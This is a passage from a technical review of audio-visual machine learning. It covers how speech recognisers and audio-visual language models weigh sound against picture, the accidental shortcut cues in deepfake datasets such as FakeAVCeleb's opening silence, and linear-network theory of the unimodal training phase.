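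The balance can also change within a sentence. On long, clean utterances, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share rose from 65% at the start of the transcript to 71% at the end, and Omni-AVSR's rose from 63% to 72%. At -10 dB, both shares dipped around the middle and then rose. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the words already transcribed help the model interpret the noisy sound. AV-HuBERT's share varied by less than three percentage points.

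### Influence and benefit

Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that recognisers have a persistent audio bias, because they expected near-complete dependence on the lips at -10 dB. They have good evidence that recognisers shift towards the lips as noise increases, but much weaker evidence that the remaining audio share is too high.

The main difficulty is that the shares measure influence, whether or not it helps. If one slice of sound raises a word's log-probability by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, their net effect is zero, but they add 1 to audio's total. Noise that pushes the recogniser in contradictory directions can therefore give audio a large share. The word may also be wrong, since the calculation uses whatever the recogniser wrote. Sampling error also inflates the size of small credits. In the three models built on language models, which have equal numbers of audio and video slices,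 this would pull the shares towards 50%.

Replacing slices with zeros creates inputs unlike those in normal use, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because information is missing. Cappellazzo and colleagues reply that they masked inputs in the same way in every condition. Consistent masking supports comparisons between noise levels better than it supports the figure of 38% to 46%.

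Nobody knows the ideal balance between audio and video, and it can't depend on the signal-to-noise ratio alone. At -10 dB, word error rates were between 26.3% and 40.9% in babble but only between 2.6% and 7.8% with music or environmental sounds, probably because the voice was much easier to pick out. The recognisers also shifted less towards video with music and environmental sounds, as they should if the audio was still useful.

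A more direct test would compare error rates at -10 dB with and without the sound. If removing the sound lowered the error rate, the recogniser would be relying on it too much. AlMarri and colleagues found this pattern in their violence detector, but Cappellazzo and colleagues removed inputs only from clean speech.

At -10 dB, audio's share in Omni-AVSR was about 45% to 46% for both well and badly transcribed utterances, and its share in Whisper-Flamingo showed no consistent trend as errors increased. If too much reliance on sound caused most of the errors, the worst transcripts would probably have the highest audio shares. These results don't rule out a bias toward audio that harms all utterances equally.

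### Removing inputs from audio-visual language models

An audio-visual language model is a large language model that receives encoded sound and video along with a written prompt and answers in text. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, compared two of these models, VideoLLaMA 2.1 and VITA 1.5, with the much smaller classifier CAV-MAE. They trained all three on two collections of labelled clips. In VGGSound, sound is the more informative modality, while in Kinetics50, a collection of human actions, it is the picture. The accuracies were:

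| Dataset and model | Both | Video only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound, CAV-MAE | 65.5% | 26.4% | 51.9% |
| VGGSound, VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 63.1% | 49.1% | 44.1% |
| VGGSound, VITA 1.5 | 32.0% | 43.0% | 13.0% |
| Kinetics50, CAV-MAE | 82.3% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| Kinetics50, VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 78.9% | 76.6% | 17.1% |
| Kinetics50, VITA 1.5 | 83.6% | 84.3% | 9.9% |

CAV-MAE did better with sound alone on VGGSound and with video alone on Kinetics50, which matches the modality that carries more of the information in each dataset. Both language models did better with video alone than with sound alone on both datasets. VITA 1.5 improved from 32.0% to 43.0% on VGGSound when the sound was removed.

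VITA did poorly with sound partly because of its visual preference and partly because it sometimes treated speech in a clip as an instruction. Given a clip of a man talking at his desk while opening and closing drawers, it offered to help him instead of naming the event.

VideoLLaMA 2.1 does use sound. On VGGSound, its accuracy averaged 44.5% with corrupted sound and 51.8% with corrupted video. It scored 49.1% with no sound at all, so it would have done better without the corrupted sound. On Kinetics50, by contrast, corrupted video cut its accuracy from 78.9% to 44.4%, while corrupted sound cut it only to 75.4%.

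### Sound that never reaches the answer

A model might neglect sound because it fails to recognise it, or because it recognises the sound but doesn't use it. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (April 2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues used internal probes to distinguish these two causes. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and repeated parts of the work on MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1.

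One probe used 250 YouTube clips with their own soundtracks and 250 more with soundtracks that didn't fit the picture, such as a bird on a wire with the sound of a man talking and water running. The models had to describe what they saw and heard. Another language model scored each description against human captions of the sound. The scores agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.82). Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% for sound on the matched clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

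Selvakumar and colleagues tested whether the model had recognised the sounds by translating its internal state at each audio position into the closest word in its vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. The resulting words included "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", and some were in Chinese. For the mismatched clips, these words covered 61.4% of the sound content. In the other two models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1, they covered 75.4% and 59.9%. The written descriptions from those two models covered 22.1% and 34.1%, respectively.

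The gap probably looks larger than it is, because the internal score only counts how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words, while the score for written descriptions also falls when the model invents a sound. Even so, sounds missing from the description were often present inside the model. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) also reports that several models answered better, without retraining, when a procedure separated perceiving the inputs from inferring the answer.

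Attention knockouts show where the model loses sound information. Selvakumar and colleagues asked the model what it heard and blocked the generated words from attending to either the picture or the sound, nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the sound in the last layers cut the audio score by up to half, while blocking the picture there raised the score by about 50% in relative terms. A knockout puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which would normally make its answers worse, so the improvement is strong evidence that the picture had been interfering. The other two models showed the same effect, though it was weaker in MiniCPM-o.

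On matched clips, blocking the sound lowered the model's performance by only about 10%, because it could still guess most sounds from the picture. An ordinary test with natural videos would therefore overestimate how well the model recognizes sounds from audio.

Selvakumar and colleagues then tested whether the model had inherited this behavior from earlier models. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model for pictures and text, the same video without sound, along with the text that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. For word pieces describing sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction matched what Qwen2.5-Omni had written 66% of the time, and one of its top three predictions matched 85% of the time. They repeated the test with InternOmni, whose developers had built it directly from the picture-and-text model InternVL, and 71% of the word pieces matched InternVL's top prediction.

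This fits the idea that audio-visual models inherit a habit of relying on the picture, but the percentages exaggerate it. Half of the Qwen clips had matching sound, so the picture was a fair guide to what was audible. The preceding text also makes many word pieces easy to predict, whatever the model sees or hears. Better evidence comes from a mismatched clip that showed a helicopter over a city, with the sound of a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's noise as "clear and distinct", as the picture-only model would have predicted, but it also mentioned the child, which that model would not have predicted.

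### Conflicts between sound, picture and text

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduces 8,000 test items in which an image, a sound and a text each point to a different answer. For example, the image may show a cat while the sound is a dog barking and the text names a horse. No source is more trustworthy than the others, so the right response is to point out the conflict. Each image is either a photograph or a written statement such as "A cat is involved here", and each sound is either a real recording or a spoken statement.

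Five models were tested with all four combinations of image and sound: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Qwen3-Omni-30B, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. In 18 of these 20 cases, the most common response was to follow the image, often in more than 60% of answers. Following the sound alone was usually the least common single-source response, typically below 10%.

The form of the evidence strongly affected which modality the models followed. When the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of answers if the image was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a written statement. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound in 0.9% of answers if the sound was a recording and 25.4% if it was a spoken statement. Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the encoders were trained. Vision encoders typically learn to recognise what a picture shows, while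 many audio encoders are first trained for speech recognition and are better at recognising words than sounds such as barks or engines.

The order of the inputs also affects which one a model follows. When both image and sound were verbal statements, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of answers if the image came first and 17.4% if it came in the middle. Averaged over all six orders, Gemma 4's most common response in every condition was still to follow the image. Qwen2.5-Omni also followed the image most often when it was a photograph, but when the image was a written statement, the model most often acknowledged the conflict.

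Piao and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5-Omni to predict which source the answer would follow, using the model's internal state just before its first word. For images, accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni peaked at about 80% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most probes did better than guessing within the first two layers, which may mean that the preference forms early. But if a model follows images more for some topics than for others, a probe could predict the source from the topic alone.

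When both the image and the sound contained verbal statements, adjusting Gemma 4's word scores to favour what it would output from sound alone reduced answers that followed the image from 74.9% to 38.8%. Answers that acknowledged the conflict rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. The model still rarely followed the sound, and it followed the text somewhat more often. Suppressing the image therefore doesn't by itself make a model rely on the sound.

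Models don't always follow the picture when it conflicts with the sound, however. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on about 3,400 questions that required combining or choosing between sources. The models averaged only 33% on the hardest type, in which an event had a visible cause but a voice blamed something else. Presumably they often accepted the voice's explanation, which would fit Piao and colleagues' finding that spoken claims have more influence than other sounds.

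The share of attention a modality receives is weak evidence of how much a model relies on it. Mukherjee and colleagues consider text the dominant modality because it received 87% to 95% of the attention in the models they examined. But in Selvakumar and colleagues' tests, blocking the picture changed the answers even though the words of the prompt received at least 60% of the attention in every layer.

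### Tracing individual words

In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (November 2026) traced individual words in the captions that nine open models wrote for 300 videos with labelled sounds. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two versions of MiniCPM-o, two sizes of video-SALMONN 2 Pro, VideoLLaMA 2.1, Ola-7B and Audio-Visual Flamingo.

A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. The method splits the score of the chosen word into parts:

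score = video + audio + prompt + earlier text + terms that belong to no source

The parts add up to the actual score with an average error of 0.11%. Each part shows how much the model read from positions of that type, given its actual attention weights. A position may also carry information from other positions. For example, the word "crying" may pass information about a sound to a later word.

For words naming the source of a sound, such as "baby", video positions supplied 22% to 41% of the score and audio positions supplied 0% to 10%. For words naming the sound itself, such as "crying", video supplied 14% to 30% and audio 1% to 12%. Video leads partly because it usually takes up far more positions than sound. Per position, audio contributed more than video in eight of the nine models.

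Cascone and colleagues also swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, such as a croaking frog and a chainsaw. How often a caption mentioned the sound varied widely between models:

| Model | Only the seen event | Only the heard event | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 19 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 14 | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Ola-7B | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
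| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

When a caption did mention the heard event, the models relied mainly on audio for the words describing it. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio contributed an average of 5.90 to the scores of these words, and video contributed 0.00. This pattern held in all six models that produced enough such words to judge.

In Cascone and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the heard event in 28 of 50 captions, so it appears to use sound more than it did in Selvakumar and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because Cascone and colleagues checked only whether each caption mentioned a single clear sound, while Selvakumar and colleagues scored whole descriptions and penalised invented sounds. Cascone and colleagues' prompt also asked for "the scene and its sounds together".

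The tracing also shows how removal tests can mislead. When Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence but kept the caption fixed, audio's contribution to source words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B fell by 0.66, video's rose by 0.69, and the total score hardly changed. A removal test alone would have suggested that the model did not use the sound.

Silence and black frames were not neutral substitutes for the original sound and video in MiniCPM-o 4.5. When both were used, the median score of the caption's words rose from 106.75 to 129.38, even though the input no longer contained the evidence for those words. The zeros used in the Shapley test of speech recognisers could also have had side effects.

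### Tests of stronger models

Internal probes have mostly covered open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. Tests that need only a model's answers can be run on those systems too. In *Tri-PvP*, Gemini 3 Flash showed the same preference for images as the open models. In *C³PO*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% of the questions right, compared with 44% for the best open model and 89% for people. Mukherjee and colleagues used another Gemini model to write and check the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

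Stronger models combine sound and picture when a question requires it. *OmniReasoning* (2026) compared answers from both inputs with answers from each alone. On its multiple-choice questions about video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.4% with sound, 26.1% with video and 51.7% with both. Only 41.9% of the questions were answerable from sound alone or video alone, so the model solved some by combining the two. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus showed a similar gain. Gemini's sound-only and video-only scores are also much closer together than those of VideoLLaMA 2.1 and VITA 1.5 on Kinetics50, though the questions are very different.

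*Omni2Web* (2026) tested whether models use the timing between sound and picture. The models had to build websites from recordings in which speech accompanies cursor movements. Shifting the sound by five seconds, without changing its content, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 11.7 points and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's by 13.7. A model that relied on the picture alone, or that processed the two streams separately, would have lost less.

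These results show that the models use both inputs when the inputs complement each other, but not which input they follow when the two conflict. The overall scores of newer models have the same limit, because a model can improve on joint input whether it has a strong visual preference or none. For example, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 63.4 on OmniVideoBench, up from its predecessor's 53.8, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher still.

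### Why the two kinds of model lean in opposite directions

Speech recognisers rely mainly on sound, while most of the language models tested rely mainly on vision. The lack of a consistency term might allow a model to rely mainly on one modality, but some other factor must determine which one.

Which modality a model uses depends partly on how informative each one is. Sound carries more information than lip movements about which words someone spoke, and pictures carry more than sound about most everyday scenes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because VideoLLaMA 2.1 and VITA 1.5 did better with video alone even on VGGSound, where sound is more informative. CAV-MAE, trained on the same clips, did better with sound alone.

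The language models' earlier training may explain the difference, because many of them start from a model that already handles pictures and text, or learn from data made up mostly of picture-and-text examples. Whisper-Flamingo's audio shares differ greatly between LRS2 and LRS3, which also suggests an effect of earlier training, in that case of its video encoder.

Further training can change which modality a model follows. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) retrained a model that tended to answer questions about sound from the image. In 67 of the 260 development cases where sound and image conflicted, the original model followed the image, while both the retrained model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning followed the sound. This suggests that the architecture doesn't force the model to follow the image, though it doesn't show that the original training went wrong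 because it lacked a consistency term.

The probes also show that language models guess sounds from visible objects. This works in most natural videos but fails when the source is off screen or the visible object is silent, so it is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. None of these probes tested an active speaker detector, so they don't show whether the detectors in Hong and colleagues' study learned a similar shortcut.

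It is also not clear that a consistency term would remove this shortcut. If a silent dog is on screen while a siren sounds off screen, the sound and the picture disagree, and penalising that disagreement could make the model more likely to detect a bark. Selvakumar and colleagues instead recommend training on mismatched clips, so that guessing the sound from the picture gives the wrong answer.

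## Accidental clues in training data

Models can guess a sound from a visible object in most videos, but some other cues work only because of how a particular dataset was built. Researchers can isolate the effect of these cues more easily, by removing them from the test clips, keeping everything else the same and measuring how far the score falls. The best-documented audio-visual example is a silence of about 30 milliseconds in a collection of deepfakes, which are videos with a synthetic or altered face, voice or both.

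### The silence in FakeAVCeleb

FakeAVCeleb contains 500 real clips of celebrities talking and about 19,500 fakes, which have a swapped face or altered lips, a cloned voice, or both. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing scores 50%.

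Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* that the fake clips open with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence that the real clips lack. This silence alone separated fake from real with an AUC of 98.4%. It is shorter than a single video frame, so a viewer is unlikely to notice it.

In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) then measured the silence separately for each kind of fake. They applied a 20-decibel threshold to the start of each soundtrack and counted only silences of at least 20 milliseconds. Every kind of fake with a cloned voice had the silence. One system, SV2TTS, produced all the cloned voices, so the voice-cloning step is the likely source.

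Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar problem in sound-only data in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, which examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. The real recordings had longer silences, probably because developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training data. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a detector flags real speech as often as it misses fake speech, and guessing gives 50%. A stronger network given whole recordings had an equal error rate of 7.35%, which rose to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings.

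ASVspoof is still in use, and classifiers still rely on the length of the silence in its recordings. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a classifier on each of the 12 layers of a speech encoder. Trimming silence from only the test audio raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. A classifier that used only silence worked on ASVspoof but was close to chance on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The length of the silence is therefore a shortcut in the strict sense, because it predicts the label in one collection but not in the other.

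### Scores with and without the silence

Klemt and colleagues tested how much a detector depends on the silence in FakeAVCeleb. They built SIMBA, a deliberately simple detector that encodes sound and video separately and concatenates the features. SIMBA receives 16 frames of each clip, either consecutive or five frames apart, with the matching sound. The excerpt can start at a fixed or random point. One version of SIMBA only separates real from fake, while the other also identifies the kind of fake.

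The hardest test used real video with a cloned voice, a combination that Klemt and colleagues left out of training. The AUCs before and after they trimmed the silence were:

| Frames | Start of excerpt | Real or fake only | Also identifies kind of fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | Fixed | 74.3% → 38.7% | 100.0% → 53.7% |
| Consecutive | Random | 67.1% → 63.0% | 93.9% → 92.6% |
| Five apart | Fixed | 92.7% → 47.6% | 100.0% → 96.4% |
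| Five apart | Random | 81.0% → 79.2% | 99.3% → 98.5% |

With consecutive frames and a fixed start, the version that identifies the kind of fake fell from almost perfect to little better than guessing. The simpler version fell below 50%, meaning it tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than fakes. On fakes with altered video, trimming lowered these detectors' scores by less than 10 points because they could still detect the fakes from the picture.

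Starting training excerpts at random points nearly eliminated the drop in performance. A random excerpt rarely includes the first 30 milliseconds of a clip, so the silence there no longer predicts the label during training. Klemt and colleagues largely removed the dependence on this silence without a consistency term, since SIMBA's training loss adds up three classification errors, one from the sound, one from the video and one from both, and none of them compares the audio embedding with the visual one.

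Spacing the frames out, which lengthens the excerpt from 0.6 to three seconds, also helped one version of SIMBA, perhaps because silence then makes up a smaller part of the excerpt. It didn't help the simpler version, so longer excerpts aren't a reliable fix.

A newer collection, DeepSpeak v1, has a weaker form of the problem. Its silences are spread fairly evenly across real and fake clips, but fakes from two lip-synchronisation methods are overrepresented among the shortest ones. On those fakes, SIMBA lost 4 to 9 points after trimming when it had trained on consecutive frames with a fixed start, but at most about 2 when it had trained with random starts.

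### Detectors that never see a fake

Smeu and colleagues also compared detectors trained on labelled fakes with detectors trained only on real videos. MDS measures how badly sound and picture match, but it learns to do so from clips labelled real or fake. Its detection score fell from 90.4 to 73.8 after trimming. AVAD learns from real videos how sound and lip movements normally line up in time and flags clips that depart from this pattern. Its detection score didn't change after trimming.

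The difference comes from how the two detectors train. MDS can reduce its training error by giving a high mismatch score to any clip that opens with silence, whether or not the lips match the voice. AVAD trains without fake clips, so it can't learn that silence predicts the label "fake". Both detectors compare sound with picture, so that comparison alone did not prevent the shortcut.

In *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer sign that FakeAVCeleb is too easy. They gave the speech recogniser AV-HuBERT random weights instead of training it. A linear probe still reached an AUC of 99.8% on its audio features and 83.8% on its visual features.

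Testing on a second dataset, AV-Deepfake1M, didn't expose the problem because it also has the opening silence. The dataset contains over a million videos with short altered passages. A classifier trained on the random audio features from AV-Deepfake1M scored 97.8% on FakeAVCeleb, and one trained on FakeAVCeleb scored 92.0% on AV-Deepfake1M. On deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, the same two classifiers scored 46.4% and 41.9%.

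Trained audio encoders also use the silence, but they don't rely on it alone. Boldisor and colleagues scored each moment of a clip separately, a simple technique related to the attribution methods used on speech recognisers. The scores rose during both the opening silence and the altered passages. The random network was much worse at locating the altered passages. A detector can therefore learn a shortcut and a genuine cue together, and its total score doesn't show how much each contributes.

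Boldisor and colleagues then used the random features for two tasks that train only on real videos. One model predicted the next moment's features from earlier ones and treated large errors as signs of a fake. The other learned which audio frame belongs with which video frame. The AUCs on FakeAVCeleb were:

| Features | Trained on labelled fakes | Next-moment prediction | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
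| Random | 95.0% | 75.4% | 50.3% |
| Trained AV-HuBERT | 100% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The 75.4% result suggests that training on real videos doesn't always prevent a model from learning accidental clues. If real clips never open with silence, a model trained on them may flag an opening silence as abnormal. Synchronisation avoided this, but the 50.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can't align random features may produce meaningless scores. AVAD's unchanged score is better evidence, since AVAD does detect fakes.

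However, real-only training scored lower on AV-Deepfake1M, where synchronisation with the trained features reached 87.3%, against 97.2% for the classifiers trained on labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb. Some of that gap may come from the silence that both collections share.

### Clues that trimming leaves behind

Trimming removes one known clue, but the data may contain others. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) ranked FakeAVCeleb clips by megabytes per second, without opening the files, and reached an AUC of 85.8%. Their test set had only 140 clips, but the same method reached 91% on a much larger dataset. On a third dataset, it did no better than guessing. The differences in file size may arise because the fakes went through an extra round of compression. Nobody has yet tested whether that leaves traces in the sound or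 picture that a detector could use.

There may be a visual counterpart. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran a leading video-only detector on a real recording of a person in conversation. The detector flagged the person as fake mostly in silent stretches, when the mouth barely moved.

High scores on FakeAVCeleb are therefore hard to interpret. *Less is More* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported an AUC of 99.9% on this dataset for a detector that judges sound and picture separately. The paper describes cropping the faces but doesn't mention trimming the silence. The detector may well be good, but an untrained network scores almost as high.

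Dataset builders can prevent many such clues by processing real and fake clips the same way. Huang, Au and colleagues (2026) paired each of 16,650 manipulated videos in *AV-FABLE* with an unaltered twin and put both through the same cropping, reinsertion and export steps. Classifiers that used only file metadata scored at most 54.6%. This doesn't rule out traces inside the edited passages, where the editing software may leave its own texture.

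### Captions that mostly describe sound

Labels can also make a model rely on one modality even when the training data contains no shortcut. LAVCap, a captioning model built on a large language model, was originally trained on AudioCaps, a set of clips whose captions mainly describe what is audible. *Listening without Looking* tested LAVCap by blanking its inputs, replacing them with noise or swapping in those of another clip. The paper then retrained the model on AudioVisualCaps, which has the same clips but captions that describe both sound and picture.

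The scores below are CIDEr scores, where higher is better. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases.

| Input | Trained and tested on AudioCaps | Trained and tested on AudioVisualCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Original sound and picture | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Black picture | 0.685 | 0.018 |
| Picture from another clip | 0.566 | 0.049 |
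| Silence | 0.333 | 0.141 |
| Noise instead of sound | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Sound from another clip | 0.140 | 0.137 |

After training on AudioCaps, LAVCap kept 85% of its score without a picture but only 41% without sound. Noise did more harm than silence, as it did for the violence detector in *RobustA*. Relying on sound suited the task because AudioCaps captions describe sounds, and nothing suggests that LAVCap used a false cue.

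The researchers made the new training captions by having an image-captioning model describe the picture and joining its caption to the original with "and". For the test captions, a language model merged the two descriptions and people checked the results. After retraining, LAVCap lost most of its score when either input was removed.

*Listening without Looking* describes the retrained model as less biased, which is true in the sense that it now needs both inputs. But it now seems to rely more on the picture than on the sound. LAVCap kept 21% of its score with silence and only 3% with a black picture. With the correct sound and a picture from another clip, it scored just 0.049, although the sound should have been enough for part of the caption.

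The test captions changed along with the training captions, so the two columns don't measure reliance in quite the same way. Removing the picture has to lower the score more when the reference captions describe it. A cleaner comparison would apply the same removals to both versions of LAVCap and score them against the same captions.

One comparison in the experiment used identical test captions. With both inputs intact, LAVCap scored 0.204 on AudioVisualCaps when trained on AudioCaps and 0.665 after retraining. Some of this gain comes from learning to write longer captions in the new style. But the labels changed while the architecture and clips stayed the same, so the labels helped determine what the model learned to describe. LAVCap also has a module that matches audio features with visual ones, yet the original version still relied on sound.

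### Changing the data or adding a constraint

These cases support part of Hong and colleagues' explanation. Audio-visual models learn fragile cues specific to one modality, and removing such a cue can reduce a detector's performance from near-perfect to near-chance. But the silence in FakeAVCeleb became a shortcut because it predicted the label, and random starts nearly eliminated its effect without linking the modalities.

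A consistency term that aligns the audio and video embeddings might still help. The silence is only in the sound, so an audio embedding that kept only what the sound and video share would lose it. However, when a cloned voice accompanies real video, many of the genuine signs of forgery are also only in the sound, so the embedding would lose those too. A weaker term might remove neither, because as long as the silence helps predict the labels, the encoder can store it in a few dimensions and align the rest.

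Agreement between sound and picture can also be an unreliable cue. Peng and colleagues measured the similarity between each clip's audio and visual features, and treated low similarity as a sign of forgery. This method had an AUC of 82.5% on FakeAVCeleb, where people talk to the camera, but 40.3% on a collection of general scenes, because the real clips there matched less well than the fakes.

A direct test would be to train SIMBA on untrimmed, labelled clips with a fixed start, once with a consistency term and once without. If adding the term reduced the drop caused by trimming from 46 points to 1, as random starts did, and the detector still recognised cloned voices in trimmed clips, the lack of a constraint would be a much more plausible cause. A second test would be to add 30 milliseconds of silence to the start of real clips. A detector that had stopped using the silence as a cue would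 not rate these clips as more likely to be fake.

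## Theory of joint training and of alignment

An accident in one dataset, such as the silence in FakeAVCeleb, can make a model fragile, but models often rely mainly on one input even when both are useful and neither contains an accidental clue. Theorists have studied why, using networks simple enough to describe in equations. Most of their work concerns joint training, in which a network learns from both inputs at once by reducing the error of a single combined prediction. In other papers, they study what a network learns when training also rewards agreement between the inputs.

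### The unimodal phase

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. However many layers such a network has, its prediction is a weighted sum:

ŷ = W_A x_A + W_B x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two inputs, and ŷ is the prediction of a target y. W_A is the product of the weights in all the layers that input A passes through, and W_B is the corresponding product for input B. Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the squared error.

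In a two-layer network with late fusion, inputs A and B each have two layers of their own, and the network adds the results at the end. Suppose each layer has a single weight and all the weights start at 0.01. Changing one of A's weights hardly affects the prediction while A's other weight is so small, so both grow slowly at first. As each weight grows, changes to the other affect the prediction more, and growth speeds up sharply. The same happens for B, but the speed-up comes first for the input that covaries more strongly with the target.

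If the weights for modality A grow first, the network soon predicts as well as it can from A alone. The weights for B are still tiny and slow each other's growth, so the error plateaus until they have grown too. This plateau is the unimodal phase, during which the network uses only one of its two inputs.

A two-layer network with early fusion combines inputs A and B in its first layer and passes the result through a shared second layer. Once the second layer's weights have grown, they no longer slow learning from either input. The network therefore learns from A and B almost simultaneously, with no unimodal phase.

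For late fusion, Zhang, Latham and Saxe calculated how much longer the network takes to learn B than A:

t_B / t_A = 1 + (|S_yA| − |S_yB|) / |S_yB − S_yA S_A⁻¹ S_AB|

t_A and t_B are the times at which the weights on inputs A and B reach half of their plateau values. S_yA and S_yB are the covariances of the target with A and B, S_A is the variance of A, and S_AB is the covariance between A and B. The denominator is the covariance between B and the error that remains once the network has learned all it can from A.

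Suppose y = x_A + 3x_B, where x_A has a standard deviation of 2 and x_B has one of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, S_yA = 1 × 4 = 4 and S_yB = 3 × 1 = 3. The network learns A first, although B accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in y. The ratio is 1 + (4 − 3)/3, or 1.33.

If the correlation is 0.5, S_AB is 1, so S_yA rises to 7 and S_yB to 4. The denominator is 4 − 7 × 1/4 = 2.25, and the ratio is 1 + 3/2.25, or 2.33. Stronger correlations lengthen the phase further:

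| Correlation between A and B | S_yA | S_yB | A's weight in the unimodal phase | t_B / t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | infinite |

A's correct weight is 1, but when A and B have a correlation of 0.5, it first rises to 1.75 because the network attributes part of B's contribution to A. The weight falls back to 1 when the network learns B. Until then, the network's predictions depend on a correlation that may not hold in other data.

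At correlation 1, x_A is always twice x_B, so 2.5x_A predicts y perfectly. This leaves no error from which the network could learn to use B, so it never does. A test on clean data would not detect this. But the network multiplies any noise in A by 2.5, whereas a network with weights of 1 on A and 3 on B would multiply it by 1. The second network would be more sensitive to noise in B, so using both inputs doesn't protect equally against every corruption.

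The order in which the network learns the inputs can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If the uncorrelated A were divided by 2, so that both inputs had a standard deviation of 1, the covariances would be 2 and 3, and the network would learn B first.

In a late-fusion network, the shared error affects learning only when the two inputs are correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, the network behaves like two networks trained separately, so B takes longer to learn than A but no longer than it would alone. At correlation 0.5, B takes a third longer than it would alone, because A has already removed part of the error from which the network would have learned B.

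### How the bias becomes permanent

The linear network eventually uses both inputs unless they are perfectly correlated. If training has to end before then, the bias toward one input becomes permanent. Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise, because after that the network is mostly overfitting, which means memorising quirks of its training examples.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe simulated this with two inputs of 50 numbers each. With 700 training examples, the error on new data fell along with the training error, and the late-fusion network could safely train to the end. With only 70, the network learned A and then overfitted A during the plateau, when the training error barely changed but the error on new data rose.

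Early stopping would therefore end training just after the network had learned A but before it had learned B. Training until it learned B would overfit A, and the network could then do worse than one with a single input. An early-fusion network avoids this problem because its training can stop right after it has learned both.

In deeper networks, the unimodal phase lasts longer when the inputs are combined later. Learning one input prepares the shared layers after the fusion point for the other input, and later fusion leaves fewer of these layers. The same pattern appeared in five-layer nonlinear networks that received two pictures of a handwritten digit, one of which could be noisy. In fully connected networks, the ratio of learning times rose from 1.30 with fusion in the first layer to 6.38 with fusion in the last. In convolutional networks, it rose from 1.04 to 2.53.

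This theory suggests that Light-ASD is prone to a unimodal phase because its encoders are separate. However, its extra error term for the face alone gives the visual encoder an error signal that the sound can't remove, so the model is unlikely to neglect the face.

Early fusion isn't always better. In one test, the target was the sum of input A and a nonlinear function of input B that depended on whether B's two numbers had the same sign. Late-fusion networks always learned the task, but early-fusion networks sometimes used only A, particularly when A varied a lot. Separate encoders are useful when each input needs a different kind of processing, as sound and video do. Among Ok and colleagues' speech recognisers, those that mixed sound and video from the start also did worst on unfamiliar noise.

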